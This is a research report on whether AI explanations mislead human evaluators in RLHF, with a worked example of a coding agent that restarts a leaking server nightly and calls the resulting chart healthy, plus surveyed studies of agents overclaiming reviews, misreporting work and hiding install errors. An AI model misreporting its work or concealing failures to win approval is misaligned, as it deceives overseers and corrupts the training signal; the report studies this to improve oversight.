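# How AI explanations can change what human evaluators believe, and whether training rewards it

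## Explanations, evaluators and the training signal

Developers train chatbots, coding agents and other AI systems partly on people's judgements of their output, and the systems usually explain that output to the people judging it. An explanation can help a person see whether the output is good, but it can also change what they believe about how things work, so that poor output looks good. This training rewards approval, whether the explanation informed the person or misled them.

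### Learning from judgements

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A video game has its own score, but nobody can write down a scoring rule for a helpful answer or a well-kept server, so RLHF uses people's judgments instead. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people choose between short clips of the programs' behaviour. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI companies then applied the method to language models and how ChatGPT made it famous.

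Lambert divides the process into three steps. Developers start by training a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences from evaluators. An evaluator is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose judgement supplies the training signal; typically the evaluator sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. People are far too slow to judge every output that training generates, so the developers fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts the evaluators' choices and takes their place. In its usual form it gives each response a number, *r*, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

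P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance that the evaluator will prefer A, and a two-point lead for A means a chance of about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match evaluators' choices.

In the last step the developers train the language model itself. The field calls it the policy, since it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the algorithm maximises is

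average r − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure called the KL divergence and β sets how much it counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy from drifting too far while it chases the learned reward. Some such restraint is necessary because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". Push hard enough on an imperfect score and the policy will find outputs that score well without being good.

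The reward model is a proxy for the evaluator's judgement, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the work. A perfect reward model would match the evaluator's judgement exactly, including its mistakes, and the policy would be trained on those mistakes.

RLHF is no longer the only method for this kind of training. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. A persuasive explanation does not increase the reward if the program ignores the prose. According to the web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Explanations can still affect the reward there, because they are part of the input to a model that grades written work.

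### Where explanations enter

In this report, an explanation is any text or display that comes with an answer or action and gives a reason why it is right or an account of how the system reached it. Examples include a chatbot's argument for its answer, the working that a reasoning model displays, and the summary that a coding agent writes after editing files and running commands on its own. Readers of these explanations usually see no opposing argument. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer of a system in use is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

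Evaluators rely on explanations most when they cannot check the work. This is part of the general problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), define as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish two limitations an evaluator can have. One evaluator does not see everything the system did. Another sees all of it but lacks the competence to judge it, like someone who has every line of an attempted proof and still cannot tell whether the proof is correct. An explanation is valuable to both because it can supply missing facts and a way to interpret the facts.

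Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They observe that the agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. They sampled 435 reports and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it.

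They also sorted 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected. Most of these overstated success, but 42 (12.4%) were faulty technical explanations, and 25 of those presented a cause as established when no observation had isolated it. In one case, an app played no sound, and the agent declared that a particular audio component was producing an empty stream, although the fault could have been elsewhere in the audio chain. The sample contains only claims that users caught, so it excludes any faulty explanation that permanently convinced its reader.

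In a more controlled test, described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, the agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. An evaluator who trusts such a message is rewarding the report rather than the work, as Yang and colleagues put it.

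Replacing the human evaluator with a model does not obviously help. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes AI reviewers that accepted a misleading write-up even after he had told them to look for the kind of cheating it covered up. Yang and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which a fixed text that praised itself, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model. A persuasive account that fits the particular work is harder to dismiss.

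### The leaking server

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a server program with a memory leak. A leaking program keeps taking up memory without releasing it, until the machine runs out and the program crashes. The agent can find and repair the faulty code, or it can restart the service every night to clear the memory. The restart is much easier, but it leaves the fault in place and cuts off anyone using the service at the time. The program will also still crash if a busy day fills the memory before the next restart.

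The evaluator does not read the code and sees only a chart of memory use over the past week, which repeatedly climbs and drops. The agent, which has chosen the restart, explains that this pattern is a sign of healthy memory management. The explanation is false here, because the restarts cause the drops. In other programs it is often true, because many programming languages have a garbage collector, a routine that lets discarded data pile up for a while and then clears it, which can produce the same sawtooth shape. The evaluator had been inclined to see a climbing line as a sign of trouble, but now believes it is healthy and gives the work a high rating.

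The agent could have earned that rating in other ways. Repairing the leak, for example, would have raised it by improving the work.

It could also have changed what the evaluator sees, by cropping the chart to one quiet hour or silencing the alert for each crash. The AI researcher Scott Emmons gives two examples of this in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child whose parents want the house clean sweeps the debris under the couch, and an agent installing software sends the error messages where no one will read them. Lang and Forré recount an early real case in which a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp a ball, sometimes stopped in front of it instead. The evaluators, watching on video, thought the hand had grasped the ball and approved.

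The chart is accurate and complete, and the agent does not change it when giving the sawtooth explanation. The explanation changes how the evaluator interprets the chart, and the issue here is this way of getting a higher rating.

The interpretation depends on the evaluator's world model, the beliefs about cause and effect that the evaluator uses to judge from visible evidence whether the work is good. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) describes feedback as combining what people want with what they believe, perhaps wrongly, about how their environment behaves. If users avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, a system that learns from their choices may infer that they like long routes. The evaluator of the leaking server wants a program that does not leak, both before and after reading the explanation.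 The explanation changes only the evaluator's belief about what a sawtooth means, but the training signal does not distinguish a change in belief from a change in the work.

Emmons, whose own work includes such beliefs in the mathematics of RLHF, uses "belief" to cover both the evidence a person has and the person's skill in reading it. Separating the two helps when tracing the effect of explanations. If the agent had written "I repaired the leak", it would have given the evaluator false information about one job. Most of the misreporting that Yang's and Smyth's groups counted is of this kind, and checking the message against a log will expose it. The sawtooth explanation instead gives the evaluator a rule for reading evidence. The rule is sound for many programs, and the log may contain nothing that contradicts it. The evaluator may then apply the rule to another agent's chart from a different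 server.

### Influence without fault, favour without intent

A good explanation is also meant to change an evaluator's world model. Suppose that the agent did repair the leak, that the program has a garbage collector, and that the evaluator believes every climbing line is a leak. Without an explanation, this evaluator would rate good work too low. The same sentence about healthy memory management would now correct a mistake, and the higher rating would be deserved. The words, the chart and the evaluator's change of mind could be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what is happening on the server. So measuring how much an explanation changed someone's beliefs is not enough to tell whether it misled them, and neither is checking whether the sentence is true in general.

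Emmons told Filan that training on approval gives a policy an incentive both to make bad work look better than it is and to inform people of good work they would otherwise underrate. Which incentive is stronger will depend partly on what the policy can do. An agent that can rarely manage the repair but can always schedule a restart will get approval more reliably by scheduling the restart and giving the explanation.

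None of this requires an intention to deceive. Suppose the policy learned the remark about sawtooth charts from programmers' forums and includes it in some of its attempts. If those attempts score higher on average than the others, training makes the remark more likely, even if the policy has no model of the evaluator's mind. The reward model doesn't need one either. If it has learned that responses with such a remark tend to win, it may reward the remark even in cases where a real evaluator would have checked. Emmons and his co-authors deliberately defined deception without reference to what goes on inside the agent. Their definition covers behaviour that a system finds by trial and error, if that behaviour worsens a person's beliefs in pursuit of some other outcome.

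Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion, mostly from his own heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks. He finds that AI systems are improving faster at making their outputs seem good than at making them good, especially on work that is hard to check. He suspects that the cause is how developers grade such work in training, and does not think the systems are sabotaging it on purpose. He offers his account of what drives the systems as speculation.

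### The chain from explanation to policy

Explanations can distort training in this way only if three conditions hold. First, the explanations must change what evaluators believe. An evaluator who reads that a sawtooth pattern is healthy has to believe it, and not discount it as an agent's praise of its own work. Second, the changed belief must lead to different feedback. A developer might accept that the chart looks fine and still mark the work down because no code has changed. Third, training must reinforce the explanations that get better feedback. The policy has to produce such explanations often enough, the reward model has to reproduce the evaluator's error, and persuasion has to earn more reward than honest repair at the policy's level of skill.

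An experiment can show that a text changes people's beliefs without asking them to rate anything, so it may not show whether those beliefs affect ratings. A training run can raise approval and leave it unclear whether the gain came from the explanation, the display or the work. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding models directly for shifting a listener's beliefs produced bigger shifts and more fabrication, but persuasion was the task. Ordinary RLHF rewards work that an evaluator approves of, so persuasion competes with doing the work well as a way to gain approval.

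## How an evaluator's beliefs enter the reward

An evaluator who cannot see everything an AI system did has to infer what probably happened and rate that. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of RLHF with such evaluators and proves what their ratings train a policy to do. The model contains no explanations, but they can be added with one change.

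### What the evaluator infers

In the model, s is a complete history of the agent's work. For the leaking server, s covers the code, every restart and the memory use from minute to minute. Each history has a true return, G(s), a number set by the evaluator's values. Suppose a server without a leak is worth 10 to the evaluator and a server that still leaks is worth 4. Repairing the leak also has a visible drawback that subtracts 1, perhaps because the service goes offline while the new code is installed. The repair then has a true return of 9, and the nightly restart has 4.

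The evaluator sees o = O(s) rather than the history s itself. The observation function O is a fixed rule that maps each history to what appears on the evaluator's screen. Several histories can map to the same o, as when a garbage collector and a nightly restart both produce a sawtooth graph.

After seeing an observation o, the evaluator gives each possible history s a probability, B(s | o). Lang and colleagues collect these probabilities in a belief matrix, B, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. The only constraint in their model is that each row adds up to 1, so the beliefs need not be reasonable.

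The server's evaluator starts out distrusting climbing lines. On seeing the sawtooth, they give the restart a 0.2 chance of having fixed the leak. The repair produces a flat line, and they give it a 0.9 chance, since a slow leak might not show within a week. To put a value on each job, they average the returns of the possible histories, weighting each by its probability:

estimated return of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

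For the restart this is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. For the repair it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4.

### From choices to a training objective

The evaluator compares two pieces of work and usually picks the one with the higher estimated return. The probability follows the same curve as in the reward model, but with the gap in scores replaced by the gap in estimated returns, multiplied by a positive number k. The higher k is, the more reliably the evaluator picks the option they think is better. An evaluator who follows this rule is called Boltzmann rational. They make mistakes, but fewer when the gap is larger. The repair's estimated return is 3.2 higher than the restart's, so with k = 1 the evaluator picks the repair in about 96% of comparisons between the two.

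Training uses the rule in reverse. From a win rate of 96% the learning system can calculate that the gap between the two jobs is 3.2, and with unlimited comparisons it can recover every such gap. But ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the histories themselves. It therefore treats 8.4 and 5.2 as what the repair and the restart are really worth (give or take a constant, which does not affect which behaviour comes out best). The learned return of a history s is

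G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here s is what happened, and s′ runs over everything the evaluator thinks might have happened. A policy π ought to maximise J(π), the average of G(s) over the histories it produces. Ordinary RLHF instead maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs(s) over the same histories. Lang and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparison data and deterministic observations, where the same history always produces the same display. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model.

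J_obs and J are equal in the special case where the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and how its environment works, and reasons perfectly, because their errors on individual jobs then cancel out on average. Such an evaluator could rate the policy correctly without looking at anything. The authors call this case unrealistic. As training turns a policy towards nightly restarts, a growing share of sawtooth charts comes from leaking servers, so a well-informed evaluator would trust the shape less. The trouble arises because B, in the model, does not adjust to the policy in this way.

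### Two errors and two failures

The evaluator can value a history too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues measure the two mistakes separately:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s) if this is positive, otherwise 0

underestimation error E⁻(s) = G(s) − G_obs(s) if this is positive, otherwise 0

On the numbers above, the evaluator overestimates the restart by 1.2 and underestimates the repair by 0.6. Averaging over a policy's histories gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). An agent's behaviour can raise or lower either average, and the paper names the four possibilities:

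| | Raises the error (misleading) | Lowers the error (informing) |
|---|---|---|
| **Overestimation** | Inflating: causes estimates that are too optimistic | Disillusioning: corrects estimates that are too optimistic |
| **Underestimation** | Downplaying: causes estimates that are too pessimistic | Justifying: corrects estimates that are too pessimistic |

Inflating and justifying both raise the evaluator's estimate, so training a policy on that estimate rewards them. The paper defines a harmful form of each by comparison with a reference policy.

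A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both its average overestimation error and its J_obs are higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if both its average underestimation error and its true return, J, are lower than the reference policy's. An overjustifying agent tells the evaluator something true, but gives up more to do so than the evaluator would want. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

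The reference is the truly best policy, the one with the highest J. Emmons explained this choice to Filan by comparing an agent that does nothing with one that reads the phone book aloud. The silent agent leaves you knowing less, but nobody would call its silence deceptive. Comparing with the best policy identifies errors that an agent doing the task well would not have caused.

Theorem 4.5 of the paper applies when observations are deterministic, the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy does not also maximise J_obs. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy.

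The proof is short. No history is both overestimated and underestimated, so G_obs(s) − G(s) always equals E⁺(s) − E⁻(s). Averaged over a policy's histories, this becomes

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

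This argument applies regardless of why the evaluator's estimate is wrong. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off wherever a system maximises how good people believe the world to be, whatever the training method, though he wanted to recheck the mathematics before committing to that. The theorem does not treat every overestimate as a failure. In one of the paper's small examples, the evaluator overestimates the policy that RLHF selects, but that policy is still the best one available.

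Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result in terms of the size of each policy's evaluation error, J_obs − J. A worse policy can have the highest J_obs only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the true return it gives up. Choosing the restart over the repair gives up 5. The evaluator's estimate is 1.2 too high for the restart and 0.6 too low for the repair, so the errors favor the restart by only 1.8, and the repair still gets the higher reward.

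### The simulated installations

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. In the first task, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. The driver alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent also suppressed the error message. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it or failed and hid the error.

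Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator thinks a silent log is as likely to mean a hidden failure as no attempt. They then value the silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for no attempt and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure gets −4, so hiding the error message gains 2 points whenever the installation fails. The trained policy hid the message. Its true return averaged 3, against 3.5 for an agent that made the same attempt openly, but the evaluator's estimate averaged 4.5, which is an example of deceptive inflation. With these values, hiding a failure raises the evaluator's estimate as long as they think the chance that a silent log means a hidden failure is below five in six.

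More suspicion did not simply solve the problem. In another experiment, CUDA installation succeeded only 10% of the time, and the evaluator thought a silent log had a 90% chance of concealing a failure. The best course was to install the driver and stop, for a true return of 1, but the suspicious evaluator would have valued the resulting log at −4.4. This led to overjustification, in which the trained policy attempted the CUDA installation with full logging, for an average return of −2.5, because a visible failure showed that it was hiding nothing.

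In the second task, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work that by default reports nothing when it installs correctly. When the evaluator was 90% confident that no output meant a successful install, the trained policy skipped NumPy. When the evaluator's confidence was 10%, the policy printed a long log that the evaluator did not want to read.

These results check the derivation and say nothing about how people behave, because the evaluator was a formula. The authors gave the learning algorithm exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories in each task, fitted a reward to them and calculated the best policy for that reward. They then varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalty for the unwanted behaviour. In the CUDA task the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy task it did so apart from four mismatches. (Telling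 the algorithm what the evaluator believes recovered the best policy in three of four cases, which bears on remedies.)

The trained policy depends heavily on B, so an evaluator could in principle choose how suspicious to be in order to produce good behaviour. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had discussed this as "strategically choosing B". An agent that explains itself may also have some control over B.

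### Letting an explanation change B

The agent in these simulations can change what the log shows but not how the evaluator reads it. Lang and colleagues also leave the agent's own reports out of the analysis. They mention an AI system that manages your money and falsely assures you that the money is growing, but they set this problem aside by assuming that observations depend only on the environment's state, not directly on the agent's actions.

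The paper's rational evaluator knows how the environment behaves and how it produces observations, and is unsure only about the policy. This evaluator already knows what can cause a sawtooth, so an explanation of memory management would teach them nothing. The general version of B allows the evaluator to be wrong about causes, so an explanation can change the evaluator's beliefs about them.

The next step is this report's extension of the model, and Lang and colleagues should not be held responsible for it. Let m be the message that comes with the work, and let B_m be the evaluator's beliefs after reading it. Then

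estimated return of o after reading m = sum over all s of B_m(s | o) × G(s)

Suppose the evaluator accepts the sawtooth explanation and now gives the restart a 0.95 chance of being a fix. The estimate for the restart becomes 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. A perfectly Bayesian evaluator could also reach the 0.95 probability by wrongly assuming that the AI draws its evidence impartially from the truth, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out.

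| | True return | Estimate before the explanation | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly restart | 4 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Repair | 9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

With k = 1, the restart now wins about 79% of comparisons, up from 4%. Its overestimation error has risen from 1.2 to 5.7. The chart, the server and the evaluator's values are unchanged, so the whole increase comes from one changed row of the belief matrix. In Li and colleagues' terms, the restart's advantage in evaluation error has grown from 1.8 to 6.3, which now exceeds its 5-point disadvantage in true return.

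A somewhat less convincing explanation could still have put the restart ahead of the repair, which happens once the evaluator gives the restart more than about a 0.73 chance of being a fix. If the evaluator gives it a 0.5 chance, the restart is worth an estimated 7 and wins about 20% of comparisons. Restarting would not then be the best-scoring behaviour, but a policy that sometimes restarts the server anyway would score better if it included the explanation.

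By the paper's definition, the restart is deceptive inflation relative to the repair, since both its overestimation error and its J_obs are higher. It also counts as overjustification, because the evaluator underestimates the repair by 0.6 but does not underestimate the restart, and the restart has the lower true return. But the agent did not sacrifice return in order to inform anyone. Both labels also apply to the agent that skips NumPy in the paper's results, so the overjustification label is not always evidence that an agent made an extra effort to show its work.

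A better way to isolate the explanation's effect is to compare the restart that includes the message with the restart that omits it. The paper instead always uses the truly best policy as its reference, and Theorem 4.5 does not cover this new comparison. But the comparison does show how much of the overestimate the message caused, which the theorem leaves open.

If the agent did repair the leak and the sawtooth comes from a garbage collector, the same shift in belief makes the evaluator's estimate more accurate. Without an explanation, the evaluator would estimate the return at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4.2, when the true return is 9. If the message raises their belief that the leak is repaired to 0.95, the estimate again rises by 4.5, to 8.7, and the underestimation error falls from 4.8 to 0.3.

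B_m is not strictly needed for a message that affects only how the evaluator judges the work it accompanies. Such a message is one more thing the evaluator sees, so if o includes the text as well as the chart, a single fixed B with more rows can describe its effect. The theorem still holds as long as the same history always comes with the same message. In this case, B_m is mainly a way to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the display.

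No single G_obs could describe an evaluator's choices if the evaluator remembers what an explanation taught them. They may apply the sawtooth rule tomorrow to a chart that comes with no explanation, or apply it now to the competing response in the same comparison. In the worked example, the repair's estimate stays at 8.4 because its chart is flat. If that chart had also been a sawtooth, the explanation might have raised both estimates and helped the restart little. The value of a response would then depend on what the evaluator had read before or alongside it.

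### How real evaluators differ

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values and no memory from one judgement to the next. Some evidence suggests that B is not fixed. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues asked people to help train a self-driving car by choosing between two clips at a time, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then judged clips from the same set, which showed only legal driving.

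The people who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The belief that changed was about the car's abilities, not about what had happened in a clip. Still, what people saw earlier changed how they rated later work, which could not happen with an evaluator that had no memory. Dandekar and colleagues would call such a video calibration if it showed how the car actually drives, and manipulation if someone had picked it to mislead.

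Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people are not Boltzmann rational. They call the assumption optimistic because it makes the evaluator's values easy to recover from their choices, and they expect real problems to be at least as bad. One of their counterexamples supports this expectation. In it, two outcomes look identical but differ in value, and no pattern of choices, rational or not, would lead ordinary RLHF to the best policy. For explanations, though, the assumption is less clearly optimistic. It implies that every change in belief directly affects the ratings, which rules out a developer who accepts the chart but still marks the work down.

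The paper justifies using a single evaluator by noting that some developers have their raters follow one written constitution or specification. Such a document can standardise raters' values, but they may still hold different beliefs about sawtooth charts. Suppose some raters accept the explanation and move to 0.95 while the rest stay at 0.2. With k = 1, the restart wins most comparisons only if more than about 62% of raters accept the explanation. A misleading explanation that convinces only a large minority would therefore raise the restart's score without making it the winner.

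The agent could also change the evaluator's values, by persuading them that a leaking server hardly matters without changing their beliefs about the leak. If they came to value a leaking server at about 9.6 instead of 4, their estimate for the restart would again be 9.7. Feedback reveals only the estimate, so ratings cannot show whether a message changed the evaluator's beliefs or their values.

People also can't realistically assign a probability to every possible history of a server. In their follow-up, Lang and Forré replace histories with features, the higher-level properties that a person cares about. The estimated return becomes a sum over features, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present and how much they like it. The server example already uses only two features, whether the leak is gone and what the repair cost. With features, an evaluator can also see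 the complete history and still be wrong about which features it has. *RLHS* (2025) extends the point to the future, arguing that RLHF goes wrong wherever people are very uncertain about what they are looking at or what will happen next. An evaluator could know about the nightly restarts and still misjudge whether the server will stay up on a busy day.

Lang and colleagues could write out B for a handful of log files, but nobody can write out B_m for every paragraph of free text that an agent might produce. Li and colleagues similarly object that methods that model evaluators' beliefs require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended conversation. The 0.2 and 0.95 in the server example are assumptions, and a researcher would have to measure the corresponding values for a real explanation.

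Theorem 4.5 describes the policy with the highest J_obs, but real training may never reach that policy. Emmons told Filan that the paper assumes this policy without analysing how a learning process would arrive at it. For example, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which may have explained its work differently.

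## Do explanations help people judge AI answers, or only persuade them?

The worked example needed a large shift in belief, so the evaluator of the leaking server went from a 0.2 to a 0.95 chance of a fix. Experiments with real people mostly measure how often a person accepts an AI system's answer, which is coarser than measuring a change in probability. The most useful experiments compare answers with and without explanations and count right and wrong answers separately, because an explanation that only persuades will raise acceptance of both.

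### Acceptance and discrimination

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in user studies on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations had improved decisions in several earlier studies, but the paper points out that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team.

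Some arithmetic shows why the earlier results could mislead. Suppose a fraction q of the AI's answers are right, and a person accepts a fraction H of the right answers and a fraction F of the wrong ones. F is the false positive rate. The share of answers that the person judges correctly is

accuracy = q × H + (1 − q) × (1 − F)

If an explanation raises H and F by the same amount d, the reader's accuracy changes by (2q − 1) × d. When an AI is right 80% of the time, accepting both its right and wrong answers ten percentage points more often raises the reader's accuracy by six points, although the reader has become no better at telling them apart. The same increase in acceptance leaves accuracy unchanged if the AI is right half the time, and lowers it if the AI is right less often than that.

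Acceptance is how often people approve answers. Discrimination is the rate at which they approve right answers (H) minus the rate at which they approve wrong ones (F). Both matter when a policy is trained on human approval. The greater the discrimination, the more approval the policy gains by being right. On problems the policy cannot solve, only F matters, and anything that raises it increases the reward for a confident wrong answer relative to admitting failure.

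Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by a language model. Their 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person, then predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter got no explanation with it, and the rest read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

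People followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03), but their accuracy did not reliably change. An experiment of this size could easily miss a change in accuracy. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so following its predictions five points more often, whether they were right or wrong, would have raised accuracy by only two points. Comparing reliance on right and wrong predictions is more informative. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones even without explanations, and adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

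The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, did not increase reliance further. If anything, reliance tapered off, and people took much longer to decide. So a policy may not need such language to gain acceptance, since reasons given in an ordinary tone worked at least as well.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which got four right and four wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT write one explanation supporting the right answer to each question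 and another supporting the wrong one. Participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer was usually the more plausible one. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant, and acceptance of wrong answers had less room to rise because it started higher. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of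 wrong ones, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. With an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. Answers with neither averaged below 3, so training a policy on these ratings would have strongly rewarded explaining and barely rewarded being right. When the explanation came with sources, the gap between right and wrong answers widened to about half a point.

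Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, participants wanted to follow up on 65% of the wrong answers, and adding an explanation cut this to 28%. Follow-up questions might not have helped much. In a preliminary study, 16 people could question ChatGPT for as long as they liked. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the person ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Asking participants to try again with prompts that requested sources or challenged the answer changed only three of 47 final answers.

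Source links can only help people who click them, and 189 of the 308 participants in the main experiment never did. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because more careful people clicked, rather than because the sources helped.

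Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. One gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of South America's 430 million, which is about half, but concluded that more than two thirds of the continent's people lived there. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002). A contradiction in an explanation can therefore help readers spot a wrong answer, although most readers missed or ignored it even within a single paragraph. Training on approval would tend to remove this clue, because consistent explanations of wrong answers earn more approval than contradictory ones.

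People do not always use the evidence they have. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Everyone had the document, and some also saw either passages retrieved from it or a language model's explanation. Both aids made the judgements more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanations, which also recommended a verdict, increased reliance on the AI and led people to miss errors. The passages reduced reliance and tended to make people too sceptical of answers that synthesised information.

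### Arguments for and against

An explanation normally gives reasons for the answer it accompanies. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared explanations of this kind with ones that give reasons both for and against the answer. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

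Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw one argument for the answer and one against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | "False trust" |
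|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the group that saw no explanation had the highest false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. The result does not support the claim in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust.

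False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people with no explanation accept about 115, of which 54 are wrong. With an argument for the answer, they accept 132, of which 58 are wrong. False trust drops from 47% to 44% because the number of right answers accepted rises faster than the number of wrong ones. For a training signal, the false positive rate is more useful because it is the chance that a wrong output will win approval.

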